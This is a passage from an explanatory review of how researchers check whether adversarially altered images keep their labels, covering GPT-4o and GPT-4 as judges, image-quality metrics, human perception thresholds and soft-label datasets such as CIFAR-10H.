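Other researchers have paid similar prices for human judgements. *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026) paid workers about €124 for 2,976 assessments of altered images, or about 4 euro cents each. The workers also had to draw boxes around objects, which takes longer than choosing a rating.

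### GPT-4o as a judge of alterations

Fazlija and colleagues turned their instructions for participants into a prompt and asked GPT-4o to rate each image on the same five-point scale from modified to real. GPT-4o gave 95.8 per cent of the real photographs a positive rating. The table lists the attacks from least to most noticeable, based on the gap in people's ratings. "Flagged" means GPT-4o gave the image a negative rating.

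| Attack | GPT-4o's average rating | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 0.50 | 29.5% |
| ACA | −0.63 | 61.4% |
| SemanticAdv | −0.91 | 89.1% |
| DiffAttack | −1.51 | 88.7% |
| cAdv | −1.41 | 90.2% |
| NCF | −1.50 | 94.7% |

GPT-4o's average ratings ranked the attacks in nearly the same order as people's did, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But GPT-4o rated AdvPP's images as more likely real than modified, while people rated them as more likely modified. A researcher who relied on GPT-4o would have concluded that most of AdvPP's changes go unnoticed.

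Fazlija and colleagues recommend GPT-4o only as a preliminary screen. This is sensible if researchers use it to reject attacks. When GPT-4o flags nearly all of an attack's images, people will probably notice the changes too, so researchers can save the £215. When it accepts the images, researchers still need to ask people. GPT-4o was not asked what the images showed, so these results do not measure label preservation.

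### Image metrics

A Fréchet distance summarises two sets of images by the average and spread of features that a neural network extracts from them, and measures how far apart the two summaries are. If the features have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, the squared distance is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ ).

A per-image quality score assigns a separate number to each image. TOPIQ, which did best of these scores in SCOOTER, compares the altered image with its original.

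Fazlija and colleagues calculated eight metrics for each attack and combined them into one score out of 40. An attack got five points for ranking first on a metric and none for ranking last. The attacks are in the same order as before, and the numbers of images follow from the attacks' success rates.

| Attack | Images, roughly | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Average TOPIQ (higher is better) | Combined score |
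|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 240 | 1,865 | 0.359 | 17 |
| ACA | 1,270 | 793 | 0.278 | 11 |
| SemanticAdv | 420 | 1,329 | 0.458 | 21 |
| DiffAttack | 1,340 | 696 | 0.391 | 21 |
| cAdv | 910 | 548 | 0.299 | 19 |
| NCF | 2,730 | 147 | 0.346 | 31 |

NCF, the attack that people noticed most easily, has the best Fréchet distance and the best combined score. AdvPP has the worst Fréchet distance. SemanticAdv scores best on two other measures of the distance between sets of images, the kernel distance and the sliced Wasserstein distance.

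The Fréchet result may partly reflect the number of images in each set. NCF's set contains altered versions of nearly all the 2,966 photographs, so it covers almost the same scenes. AdvPP's set has about 240 images, and even 240 untouched photographs would differ in average and spread from the full collection. Across the six attacks, larger sets tended to have lower distances, with a rank correlation of −0.83. Comparing each altered set only with its own originals would remove this problem. The features used to compute the distance may also affect the result, because a network that responds mainly to content could give a red-tinted lizard almost the same features as an ordinary one.

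TOPIQ's average scores are not much better at ranking the attacks. Their rank correlation with the participants' ranking is only about 0.09, largely because of ACA. ACA's images only vaguely resemble the originals, so TOPIQ, which compares the two, gives them low scores. The participants judged each image on its own. They also tended to rate ACA's images as modified, but the gap between those ratings and their ratings of real photographs was the second smallest among the six attacks. Any metric that needs the original has this weakness when it is used to test whether an image looks altered to someone who hasn't seen the original.

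Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 metrics of this kind with people's ratings of each altered image, and TOPIQ matched the ratings most consistently. Its rank correlation with them was 0.459 for SemanticAdv and 0.267 for DiffAttack, but between −0.057 and 0.135 for the other four attacks. Noise in the human ratings explains some of the low correlations, since most of NCF's images had only one or two ratings. Noise is a less likely explanation for AdvPP, where the correlation was 0.097 although each image had about ten ratings.

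Checking whether an image resembles a classifier's training data is not a reliable way to tell whether it is valid. Riccio and Tonella tested two automated validators that work this way and found that they matched people's judgements of validity 78 per cent of the time. The validators rejected nearly two in three of the images that people had accepted from one program, DeepXplore. They also accepted ImageNet pictures from another program, Sinvad, that people did not recognise as real-world objects, because the pictures' low-level features resembled those in the training data.

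### GPT-4 as a judge of classes

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to classify attacked images. They used a conventional attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and kept the 2,629 test images that fooled their most robust classifier. They listed the ten classes in the prompt, allowed GPT-4 to reason about the image, and asked for a class and a confidence level.

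GPT-4 named the original class for 1,160 of the 2,629 attacked images that the classifier got wrong, or 44.12 per cent. The corresponding human average is about 64 per cent, which the researchers did not publish but which can be calculated from their totals. They estimated that people would correctly label 90.46 per cent of all 10,000 attacked test images, assuming that people got right the 7,371 that the classifier got right. That leaves 9,046 − 7,371 = 1,675 correct answers for the other 2,629 images.

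If GPT-4 had been the only judge, the researchers would have called 1,469 images invalid. They called 727 invalid instead, because they accepted an image if any two of the four judges (three people and GPT-4) named its original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. GPT-4 could not validate an image alone, but its vote could be one of the two, so the count of 727 is not based purely on human judgement.

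Only the people labelled the clean versions of these images, so the comparison doesn't show how much of GPT-4's difficulty came from the attack and how much from the tiny pictures. In a preliminary test, warning GPT-4 that some images might have been attacked improved its performance by about 5 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues left the warning out of the main experiment because it included details they had not explicitly given to the people.

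### Judges that share the classifier's mistakes

A vision model used as a judge may make the same mistakes as the classifier under attack, and so reject the images that expose those mistakes. Suppose an attack produces 100 images that fool a classifier, and people would confirm that 90 of them keep their intended label. If the model misclassifies half of those 90, it confirms only 45. The error it shares with the classifier then makes the attack look weak and the classifier look robust. Different networks do share such errors. Song and colleagues made digits to fool one classifier, and some of those that people had confirmed also fooled another.

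An attacker can also optimise an image to pass an automated check. One term in Song and colleagues' search rewards pictures that a second classifier assigns to the intended class, so that classifier's agreement is not independent evidence that the picture kept its label. The search could, for example, find a shape that the second classifier labels a 3 with high confidence but no person can read. The researchers needed human workers to rule this out.

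Adversarially altered images can also mislead large models and image metrics. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) uses such images to test 11 models that rate image quality or safety. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) warns that someone could get an explicit image past a detector based on an image metric by making changes that people can't see. It proposes building the metrics on adversarially trained networks, which resist attacks better but are less accurate on clean images.

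Using a classifier to choose classes can distort a study before the attack begins. *VENOM* (2025) describes an attack that generates images from text prompts. To avoid ambiguous class names such as "drake" and "black widow", the researchers generated a picture for each name and discarded the name if a standard classifier got the picture wrong. This removes names that produce the wrong picture, but also classes that the classifier often gets wrong. Even after this step, the classifier labelled only 72 per cent of the unattacked pictures correctly. Without human labels, nobody can tell how many of the other 28 per cent were bad pictures and how many were classifier mistakes.

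### Do newer models do better?

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, so their scores understate what models can do. *Dual-Process Image Generation* (2025) compared several vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, with one human annotator who judged whether generated pictures were correct. Newer and larger models agreed with the annotator more often.

*Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compared a vision-language model with human annotators in judging whether 120 generated pictures were free of an unwanted object or feature. The model and the annotators agreed 91 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 85 to 95 per cent. Nobody had altered the pictures to fool a classifier.

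A test in *DifFRACT* (2026) comes closer to measuring label preservation. The researchers changed an image generator's internal features and asked people what had happened to the object in the picture. They gave the same task to Qwen3.6, a recent vision-language model, along with the unchanged picture. In four of five experiments, the model's answers matched an individual annotator's about as often as two annotators' answers matched each other.

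In the fifth experiment, the annotators no longer recognised a baseball bat in 114 stick-like objects, but Qwen3.6 labelled 53 of them as clear bats. The share of pictures in one set where the object had lost its identity but kept its shape was therefore 37.5 per cent by Qwen3.6's labels and 87.5 per cent by the annotators'. In a study of attacks, this kind of mistake would make invalid images count as successes. A model that matches people on most tasks can therefore still fail on the one that matters for label preservation.

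A model that passes a check against human judges may fail it if the prompt or the way the material is shown changes. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) asked 13 models whether phrases in 200 sentences were literal or figurative. Seven passed a test for replacing human annotators in at least some set-ups, and the other six never did. The models were told to ignore any accompanying image, but adding one changed about a fifth of their labels, whether or not it matched the sentence's meaning. Although this study used sentences, researchers who use a model to label attacked images should also repeat their check against people if they change the set-up.

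Some apparent checks don't show whether a model agrees with people. For *To See is Not to Learn* (2026), three people and three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) rated 60 altered image-text pairs. The paper reports the average over all six raters, which could be the same whether the models agreed with the people or their errors cancelled out. In *VisInject* (2026), the labeller described as "human" in the calibration was another model, Claude Opus 4.7, and it judged text replies to images.

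Researchers who develop new attacks and test generators still ask people about labels. For *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025), five annotators voted on whether two images showed the same item. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) defines label preservation as the share of images that people judge to have kept their class, and separately reports how often people answered "Unsure".

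### Combining people and models

A model can make the task easier for people without deciding the label. Maryam and colleagues had people choose from the expected class, the eight classes that the classifier under test predicted most often, and two options for anything else, instead of all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Researchers can also use human votes to correct a model's validity rate. Let m be the share of attacked images that the model confirms. Let s be the share of truly valid images that it confirms, and t the share of invalid images that it wrongly confirms. If v is the true validity rate, then

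m = vs + (1 − v)t, so v = (m − t) / (s − t).

Suppose a model confirms 70 per cent of 1,000 attacked images. People check a random 200 of them and find 160 valid and 40 invalid. The model had confirmed 128 of the valid images and 12 of the invalid ones, so s is 0.8 and t is 0.3. The corrected validity rate is (0.7 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3), or 80 per cent.

Researchers need to estimate s and t separately for each attack, because a model's accuracy can vary greatly between attacks, as GPT-4o's did in SCOOTER. The correction also adds little in this example. The 200 human labels by themselves give a validity rate of 80 per cent, with an interval of about 74 to 85 per cent. The estimate of t rests on only 40 invalid images, and that uncertainty alone could put the corrected rate anywhere from about 71 to 84 per cent. The model's other 800 ratings would noticeably improve the estimate only if the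 model were much more accurate.

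## How large must a perturbation be before people change the label?

How large a perturbation must be before people change an image's label depends on the image and on how the attacker alters it. Random noise with an L2 norm of 30 leaves ordinary photographs recognisable, but when researchers used a robust network to compute changes of that size, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer matched the original class. Even at 8/255, the usual perturbation limit for CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues found 727 attacked test images that their judges could not reliably match to the original class.

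### A curve and a threshold

Researchers can measure how much change people tolerate by attacking the same images with several budgets and asking people what each result shows. H(ε) is the share of answers that match the original label at budget ε. It usually starts near 100 per cent and falls as ε grows. The threshold for a chosen level τ is the smallest budget at which H(ε) drops below τ.

Suppose that H is 97 per cent at 4/255, 91 per cent at 8/255 and 45 per cent at 32/255. The threshold then lies between 4/255 and 8/255 for τ = 95 per cent, and between 8/255 and 32/255 for τ = 50 per cent. A researcher who wants to count a classifier's errors without asking people needs a high τ, because correct answers can be counted as errors when the label has changed.

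The curve doesn't fall to zero if people have to guess, because guesses among nine classes match the original label about 11 per cent of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues define a threshold for a single image x with label y:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }.

Here Δ is the change, O(x + Δ) is the label that people give the result, and ⊥ is the garbage class. A change that turns an 8 into a smear lowers H, but it doesn't count towards ε*(x), because people label the smear ⊥ rather than another digit.

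Nobody can exactly measure ε*(x), the size of the smallest change that makes people relabel x, because that would mean trying every possible change. If an experimenter turns a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, then ε*(x) for that image is at most 20 pixels. If people keep the label, the experimenter has learned much less, because a different change of the same size might have made them switch. Curves measured with weak attacks therefore overstate how much change people tolerate.

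### Noise, ordinary networks and robust networks

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, researchers altered photographs of animals and showed each to online workers for 200 milliseconds. The workers then chose from nine classes, such as dog, bird and crab. The researchers computed the changes using an ordinary network and three versions of it adversarially trained at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

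| How the researchers made the change | Effect on people, for L2 budgets up to 30 |
|---|---|
| Random noise | Answers stayed stable, by the researchers' estimate |
| Blending in a photograph of another class | People did not choose that class more often than for unaltered photographs |
| Attack on the ordinary network | Very weak |
| Attack on the network trained at budget 3 | About 90% of answers differed from the original class at budget 30 |

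Random noise does so little partly because its length is spread over many dimensions. Each photograph has D = 150,528 values (224 × 224 pixels in three colours), so it is a point in D-dimensional space. A random change of length ε moves the point only about ε/√D in any particular direction, which is about 0.08 when ε is 30. An attacker who knows a direction that leads from "dog" to "bird" can move the point the full 30 in that direction.

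Attacks on an ordinary network also use well-chosen directions, but these mostly affect the network's answers and not people's. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to such directions. The directions that still change its answers seem to affect people's answers too, although the change had to be about twice as large to reduce people's accuracy as much as a similar network's.

The training budget also mattered. Attacks on the network trained at budget 1 were a poorer guide to people's answers, and attacks on the network trained at budget 10 changed fewer answers than attacks of the same size on the network trained at budget 3.

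The 90 per cent figure does not by itself show that people saw another animal. If the photographs had become unrecognisable and people had guessed evenly among nine classes, about 89 per cent of their answers would have differed from the original label. In a second experiment, the researchers steered each photograph towards a class chosen in advance. At budget 30, people picked that class about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance, so many of these pictures had gained a new label.

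The disruption was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, though people with unlimited time might have done better.

An L2 norm of 30 is fairly large, although the paper calls these changes "low-norm". If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly, each value moves by about 20/255. An attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 can reach an L2 norm of only about 12 on the same photograph, so the 90 per cent figure does not apply to that budget.

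An attacker can also change the label with a perturbation whose L2 norm is below 30 by painting over a small object. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at a norm of 19. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) replaced a tennis ball with a strawberry at a norm of 23.2, which is smaller than the 24.3 of an almost invisible change to the same photograph.

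### Pictures seen for a moment

Attacks on ordinary networks can affect people more when people see the image only very briefly. Elsayed and colleagues tested 38 people with photographs from three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. Each photograph appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that cut short further processing of the image. People then chose between the two classes in the pair.

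The researchers computed each change against ten networks at once, after adding a layer that imitated the blur of human peripheral vision. They set the L-infinity budget at 32/255, which made the changes visible. Because the change might have caused errors just by making the picture harder to see, they also tested a control in which they turned the same pattern upside down before adding it to the photograph. The upside-down pattern has nearly the same statistics as the original but no longer lines up with the object.

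| Pair of classes | Less accurate on attacked than on clean pictures | Less accurate on attacked pictures than on the flipped control |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 29 of 35 people | 22 of 35 |
| Spiders and snakes | 19 of 24 people | 16 of 24 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 21 of 32 people | 23 of 32 |

The flipped pattern reduced accuracy less on average, so poorer image quality cannot explain the whole effect. In another condition, which used a slightly larger perturbation limit of 40/255, both available answers were wrong. For example, people might have to label an aeroplane altered towards "dog" as either "cat" or "dog". More than half the time, they chose the class that the attack targeted.

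These results apply to hurried viewers, since people with no time limit generally kept the original label. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also finds that subtle changes can influence people. But a change can influence people without changing the label. For example, a large experiment would detect a rise from 2 to 6 per cent in the share of viewers who call a cat a dog, even though nearly everyone would still see a cat.

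Forced choices can exaggerate such effects. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* suggests that people who agree with a network's wrong answer are often making an educated guess based on superficial features, such as colour, and the few answers available. An attack that makes an aeroplane brownish might lead people to choose "dog" over "cat". The same concern applies to the experiment with nine animal classes, although colour alone seems unlikely to raise the rate at which people choose a target class from 11 to 60 per cent.

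### Digits altered to change their label

Jacobsen and colleagues, and then Tramèr and colleagues in a later version of the same study, looked for small changes to MNIST digits that would make people see a different digit. This gives a much better estimate of ε*(x) than an ordinary attack, which tries to fool a classifier without changing the label people give.

To turn an 8 into another digit, their program took the training images of the other digits and allowed small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. It then found the version closest to the 8 and used it in one of two ways:

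- Under the L0 norm, which counts changed pixels, the program grouped the pixels that differed into clusters. It tried copying different combinations of clusters into the 8 and used a generator to judge which result looked most like the new digit. This halved the number of changed pixels on average.
- Under the L-infinity norm, the program moved every pixel towards its value in the other digit, by no more than ε.

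One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70 per cent of the people who saw the digit chose the same new label.

| Change to the digit | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, by program, about 26 of 784 pixels | 55% |
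| L-infinity 0.3, by program | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by program | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The figures of 55 and 21 per cent are probably a little high for the 70 per cent rule. In the 2019 text, people agreed on a new digit for 48 of the 100 images under the L0 norm, kept the old one for 34 and reached no consensus on 18. Under the L-infinity norm at 0.3, they agreed on a new digit for 14 images and kept the old one for 74, which leaves 12 without consensus. Neither version explains the difference, but the researchers also sorted the images by the most common answer, and the higher figures may come from this looser rule.

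At a budget of 0.4, the program changed 37 per cent of labels, while the person with the image editor changed 88 per cent. Testing only the program would have suggested that most digits keep their label at 0.4. For hand-made changes, the budget at which half of the digits change label lies between 0.3 and 0.4, at about 0.34 by linear interpolation.

The steep rise makes sense for pictures that are almost purely black and white. With a budget of 0.3, an editor can fade an old white stroke to 0.7 and draw a new one on the black background at 0.3, so the old stroke is still more than twice as bright. With 0.4, the values are 0.6 and 0.4, so the two strokes are much closer in brightness. With 0.5, an editor could turn any picture uniformly grey, so no image is guaranteed to keep its label.

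MNIST thresholds are a poor guide to thresholds for photographs. A budget of 0.3 is about 77/255, more than nine times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and photographs have far less contrast than MNIST digits. Some digits are also easier to change than others, and under the L-infinity norm the program's target for a 1 was always a 7 or a 4. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that one budget may not suit every image even within MNIST.

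Checking a classifier against people's labels for altered digits reveals errors that a test against the original labels would miss. One classifier had a proven accuracy of at least 87 per cent, measured against the original labels, under any attack with a budget of 0.4. Its answers matched the original labels on 96 per cent of the 100 digits that the program altered within that budget, but matched people's labels on only 63 per cent. On the hand-made digits, its answers matched people's labels 12 per cent of the time.

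### Invalid images at the usual CIFAR-10 budget

Bartoldson and colleagues attacked their best CIFAR-10 classifier with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that are not designed to change what people see. They used an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The classifier gave the original label to 7,371 of the 10,000 test images, a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent. It would have got about 630 of the other 2,629 wrong without the attack, since its accuracy on clean images was 93.68 per cent.

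The three human judges, all members of the research team, labelled the attacked images and then the clean versions, in batches of 100 over several days. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges (the three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so confidently. 1,902 images were valid, and the researchers call the other 727 "invalid adversarial data".

The rule favours the attack. If all four judges guessed at random among ten classes, at least two would be right about 5 per cent of the time. An image also counts as valid if one judge confidently sees a cat and the other three see a dog. Some of the 1,902 images would probably have failed under a majority rule.

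The researchers call 39 per cent of the invalid images, or about 284, "deceptive". In these, most people made the same wrong choice as the classifier, often because the picture now clearly showed the wrong class. The other 443 or so are "ambiguous" and show no clear object.

Removing the invalid images changes the results as follows.

| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
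| Classifier | 7,371 / 10,000 = 73.71% | 7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49% |
| Average person (estimate) | 9,046 / 10,000 = 90.46% | about 8,945 / 9,273 = 96.46% |

The classifier's number of correct answers stays the same, because it gave none of the invalid images its original label. If the deceptive images stayed in the test with the labels people gave them, the classifier's accuracy would be (7,371 + 284) / (9,273 + 284), or about 80.1 per cent.

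The human estimate of 90.46 per cent assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the classifier got right, but no person labelled them. If people mislabelled 2 per cent of these images, the estimate would fall to about 89 per cent. Some may be like the altered digits, where the classifier keeps the original answer but people see something else. This study could not detect such cases, so 90.46 per cent is best read as an upper limit for these three people.

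The figure for people also comes from images made to fool a classifier. An attacker who could target people directly, within the same perturbation budget, would probably change their labels more often.

In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, the classifier scored about 17 points below the average person, and most of its errors were on images that people could still recognise. Removing the invalid images raises both scores by nearly the same amount, so the gap hardly changes. The paper argues that classifiers are closer to human performance than they appear on the benchmark. This is true if one had assumed that people would score 100 per cent, which would have made the gap 26 points.

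The researchers also extrapolated from many training runs and predicted that accuracy under this kind of attack would level off at about 90 per cent, however much computing power is used for training. They see the match with the human estimate as evidence of a real limit. The match is suggestive, but the human figure depends on only three people and on the untested assumption about the 7,371 images.

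It is also unclear how many of the 727 labels the attack itself made invalid. People's accuracy was about 25 per cent lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, which implies that they mislabelled more than one in ten clean images. Some of these images were probably hard to label even before the attack.

Larger perturbations are more likely to change the label people give. According to Tramèr and colleagues, *On the Suitability of Lp-norms* (Sharif and colleagues, 2018) showed that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people who label CIFAR-10 images. Tramèr and colleagues also cite work in which changes of 32/255, computed with a robust network, gradually turned images of one CIFAR-10 class into another. But people in Elsayed and colleagues' study generally kept their labels at 32/255 if they had time to look. Those photographs were larger and the attacks targeted ordinary networks,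 so a change of 32/255 affected people's labels much less.

### Noticing a change without changing the label

People notice many changes that do not affect what they call the object. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, surveyed 330 people about photographs of birds. Each person saw five versions of each of ten photographs: one unaltered and four attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They had to decide whether someone had altered each image.

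People almost always missed the smallest changes. They detected changes of 4/255 more than half the time and changes of 8/255 more than 80 per cent of the time. They had seen examples of altered images beforehand, so an unsuspecting viewer would probably notice fewer of them.

Redgrave and Czajka did not ask people what the images showed. The photographs covered 200 bird species, most of which people could not have named, but it is unlikely that many people stopped seeing a bird at 4/255. On CIFAR-10, whose tiny images are easier to spoil, the judges rejected about 7 per cent of the test images at 8/255. The two studies used different images and attacks, so their results are not directly comparable, but most people seem to notice a change at a far smaller budget than the one at which most change the label.

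Researchers often describe changes within the 8/255 budget as imperceptible, but Redgrave and Czajka argue that they are too easy to notice for a truly successful attack. A visible change can still leave the label intact, so the 727 invalid images are the more serious problem for anyone counting a classifier's errors.

People don't always notice a perturbation before they change the label. Some of Bartoldson and colleagues' deceptive images may show the wrong class so convincingly that people have no reason to suspect the image was altered.

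### Images with no single measure of change

With a norm, researchers can plot how often people change the label against the size of the perturbation, although the curve differs between attacks. This doesn't work for recoloured images, because the size of a colour change doesn't reliably show whether the label still applies. Turning a red car blue changes thousands of pixels by large amounts and leaves it a car, while a much smaller shift towards green could turn another kind of lizard into a "green lizard".

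A better measure of distance would not fully solve this. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance, anyone could classify every digit correctly by finding the nearest of ten labelled examples, one for each digit. Finding an aligned distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier. Under any other distance, some changes that preserve a label will be larger than others that change it.

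Researchers can plot how often people keep the original label against the size of the change when they vary only one setting. For example, they could rotate the hue of the same photographs by 10, 20 and 30 degrees and ask people to label each version. The resulting threshold would apply only to hue rotation. It would also apply only to the classes tested, because hue matters more for recognising lizards than cars. An attack that recolours each region separately has many settings, and no single setting measures the size of the change.

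An image generated from scratch has no original to measure a distance from. Researchers could instead plot the labels people give against a setting of the attack, such as how far the search may move from its starting code. That could help them choose a safer setting for that generator, but the threshold would not carry over to another generator. They would still have to show people the images that fooled the classifier and let them answer "none of these".

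The experiment with animals did not offer that answer. The researchers sometimes started with pure noise instead of a photograph, and people then picked the intended class about 70 per cent of the time, more often than when the attack started with a photograph. For some classes, however, the pictures were often unconvincing. When there is no original object in the image, faint signs of a frog may be enough to make people choose "frog" from a list of nine animals. Researchers who counted those answers as valid labels would overestimate how many of their generated images show a frog.

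## What if people disagree about the original image?

If people already disagree about an original image, its single official label can't show whether an attack changed what they see. The most common answer can change when only one person in ten switches, or stay the same when four in ten do. Researchers can avoid this by recording a soft label, the share of people who choose each class. But measuring small changes in a soft label takes hundreds of votes per image, and most labelling studies collect three to five.

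### Fifty answers for every CIFAR-10 test image

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, created the CIFAR-10H dataset by collecting soft labels for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They recruited 2,571 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person sorted 200 images, 20 from each class, by clicking one of ten labels. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers dropped the 14 people who scored below 75 per cent on these. That left 511,400 answers, an average of 51 per image.

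Each person received $1.50 for about 15 minutes' work, so each answer cost about three quarters of a cent and a complete soft label about 38 cents.

People agreed about most of the images. Peterson and colleagues found that roughly 30 per cent of the images accounted for most of the uncertainty. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) used CIFAR-10H to score how poorly each original label fits people's answers. More than 80 per cent of the images scored below 0.1, which indicates a good fit.

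Some of the disagreement comes from the images' low resolution rather than the objects in them, and the researchers chose CIFAR-10 partly for this reason. They also didn't let people answer "none", so some of the disagreement may come from guesses.

### When several labels are correct

People can disagree about the label of even a clear ImageNet photograph if it shows several objects. ImageNet's creators searched the internet for pictures of a class, then asked people whether that class was present. A photograph of a desk could therefore be labeled "monitor" even if the computer mouse and keyboard were just as prominent.

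Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the 50,000 images that researchers use to test ImageNet classifiers:

1. They used six image models to propose labels for each image, and always included the original label.
2. If all the models agreed with the original label, they kept it without asking anyone. This left 24,889 images for people to check.
3. Five people looked at each of these images with up to eight proposed labels at a time. For each label they answered "yes" or "no" if they were 95 per cent sure, and "maybe" otherwise.
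4. The researchers combined the answers with Dawid and Skene's model of worker reliability. For animals, they counted the original label as a sixth vote, because ImageNet's animal labels often drew on expert websites.

"Are we done with ImageNet?" assigned 57,553 labels to 46,837 images and discarded the other 3,163 because no label passed review. About 29 per cent of the relabelled images showed several objects or fitted several labels with the same meaning. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which no one can reliably tell apart.

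Under the new scoring rule, a classifier is right if it gives any accepted label, so an attack does not succeed by moving it from one correct answer to another. Photographs labelled "desktop computer", for example, usually also show a monitor and a keyboard. A classifier that picked one of the accepted labels at random would match ImageNet's choice only 29.9 per cent of the time, but two leading classifiers matched it 71.1 per cent of the time. Beyer and colleagues conclude that such classifiers have learned patterns specific to the labelling process. An attack that changes only which correct label the classifier prefers, such as "monitor" instead of "desktop computer", has not made it misread the picture.

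A newer relabelling suggests that the problem is larger. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel the same 50,000 images with suggestions from models. They judged about 12 per cent of the original labels wrong. They found that 33.3 per cent of the images had several valid labels and 3.8 per cent showed nothing from ImageNet's classes.

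The annotators first tried to label every visible object, but the labels then depended on how closely each person looked. In one photograph of a balloon, they could find a minivan and a car wheel by zooming in. The team therefore decided to label only objects that people notice on first viewing.

People can disagree about an unambiguous image if they don't know the classes well. ImageNet labels one photograph "Saharan horned viper", but Volkov and colleagues traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder", a snake that looks nearly identical to anyone but an expert. If untrained workers split evenly between the two names, the resulting soft label would reflect their lack of knowledge about snakes. A classifier's error counts only if someone who knows the classes can see that it is wrong.

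### Why the top class misleads

Under the definition by Fazlija and colleagues, an attack preserves an image's class as long as the top class stays the same. To see what this leaves out, one can measure the distance between two soft labels p and q by their total variation:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_y |p_y − q_y|.

This is the smallest share of votes that would have to change to turn one soft label into the other.

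Suppose that 55 per cent of people call an original image a cat and 45 per cent call it a dog. After an attack, 45 per cent call it a cat and 55 per cent call it a dog. The distance between the two distributions is ½ (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10, but the top class has changed, so the image fails the test. A classifier that now labels the image "dog" counts as correct, although 45 per cent of people still call it a cat.

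Suppose that 95 per cent of people label an original image "cat" and 5 per cent label it "dog", and the attack changes the shares to 55 and 45 per cent. The distance is 0.40, but the most common label is still "cat", so the image passes the test. If the classifier outputs "dog", researchers record an error that nearly half of the human judges would also have made.

The top class of a disputed image can change even without an attack. If people split 55/45 on an untouched image, two panels of 51 people would choose different top classes about 36 per cent of the time.

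### Three other rules and what they cost

Researchers could instead accept an attacked image only if its soft label stays within a set distance of the original's, say 0.2. They would then reject the clear cat that became doubtful but accept the doubtful cat that became slightly more doglike. But this rule doesn't establish whether the classifier made a mistake, because if people split almost evenly between "cat" and "dog" both before and after the attack, neither answer is clearly wrong.

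Under a minimum-margin rule, the top class in the attacked image must lead the next one by, say, 20 percentage points. Both examples fail because "dog" leads by only 10 points in one and "cat" leads by 10 in the other. This rule also works for images generated from scratch, because it doesn't use votes on an original image.

Researchers could also give the classifier credit for any label that enough people accept, as Beyer and colleagues do. If the threshold is 20 per cent, both "cat" and "dog" are acceptable for both attacked images, so only a different answer, such as "frog", counts as an error.

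The table gives the number of votes needed for one attacked image, including votes on the original where the rule uses them. The "all agree" column shows how many identical answers would establish the result with 95 per cent confidence. The last column shows how many votes it takes to measure the relevant quantity to within 0.10 when the vote is close to these examples or to the threshold. The figures assume independent votes and two plausible classes.

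| Rule | 55/45 becomes 45/55 | 95/5 becomes 55/45 | Votes if all agree | Votes if close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same top class | Rejected | Accepted | 10 | about 190 |
| Distance of at most 0.2 | Accepted | Rejected | 28 | about 380 |
| Lead of at least 20 points | Rejected | Rejected | 6 | about 380 |
| Credit for any label with 20% support | Error only if the classifier gives a third label | Error only if the classifier gives a third label | 14 | about 60 |

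The distance rule requires many votes per image because chance differences between panels look like an effect of the attack. If two panels of five people vote on the same 55/45 image, their soft labels will differ by about 0.25 on average. With 51 people in each panel, the average difference is still about 0.08. Researchers using the votes in CIFAR-10H could therefore detect a shift of 0.40 but could easily miss one of 0.10.

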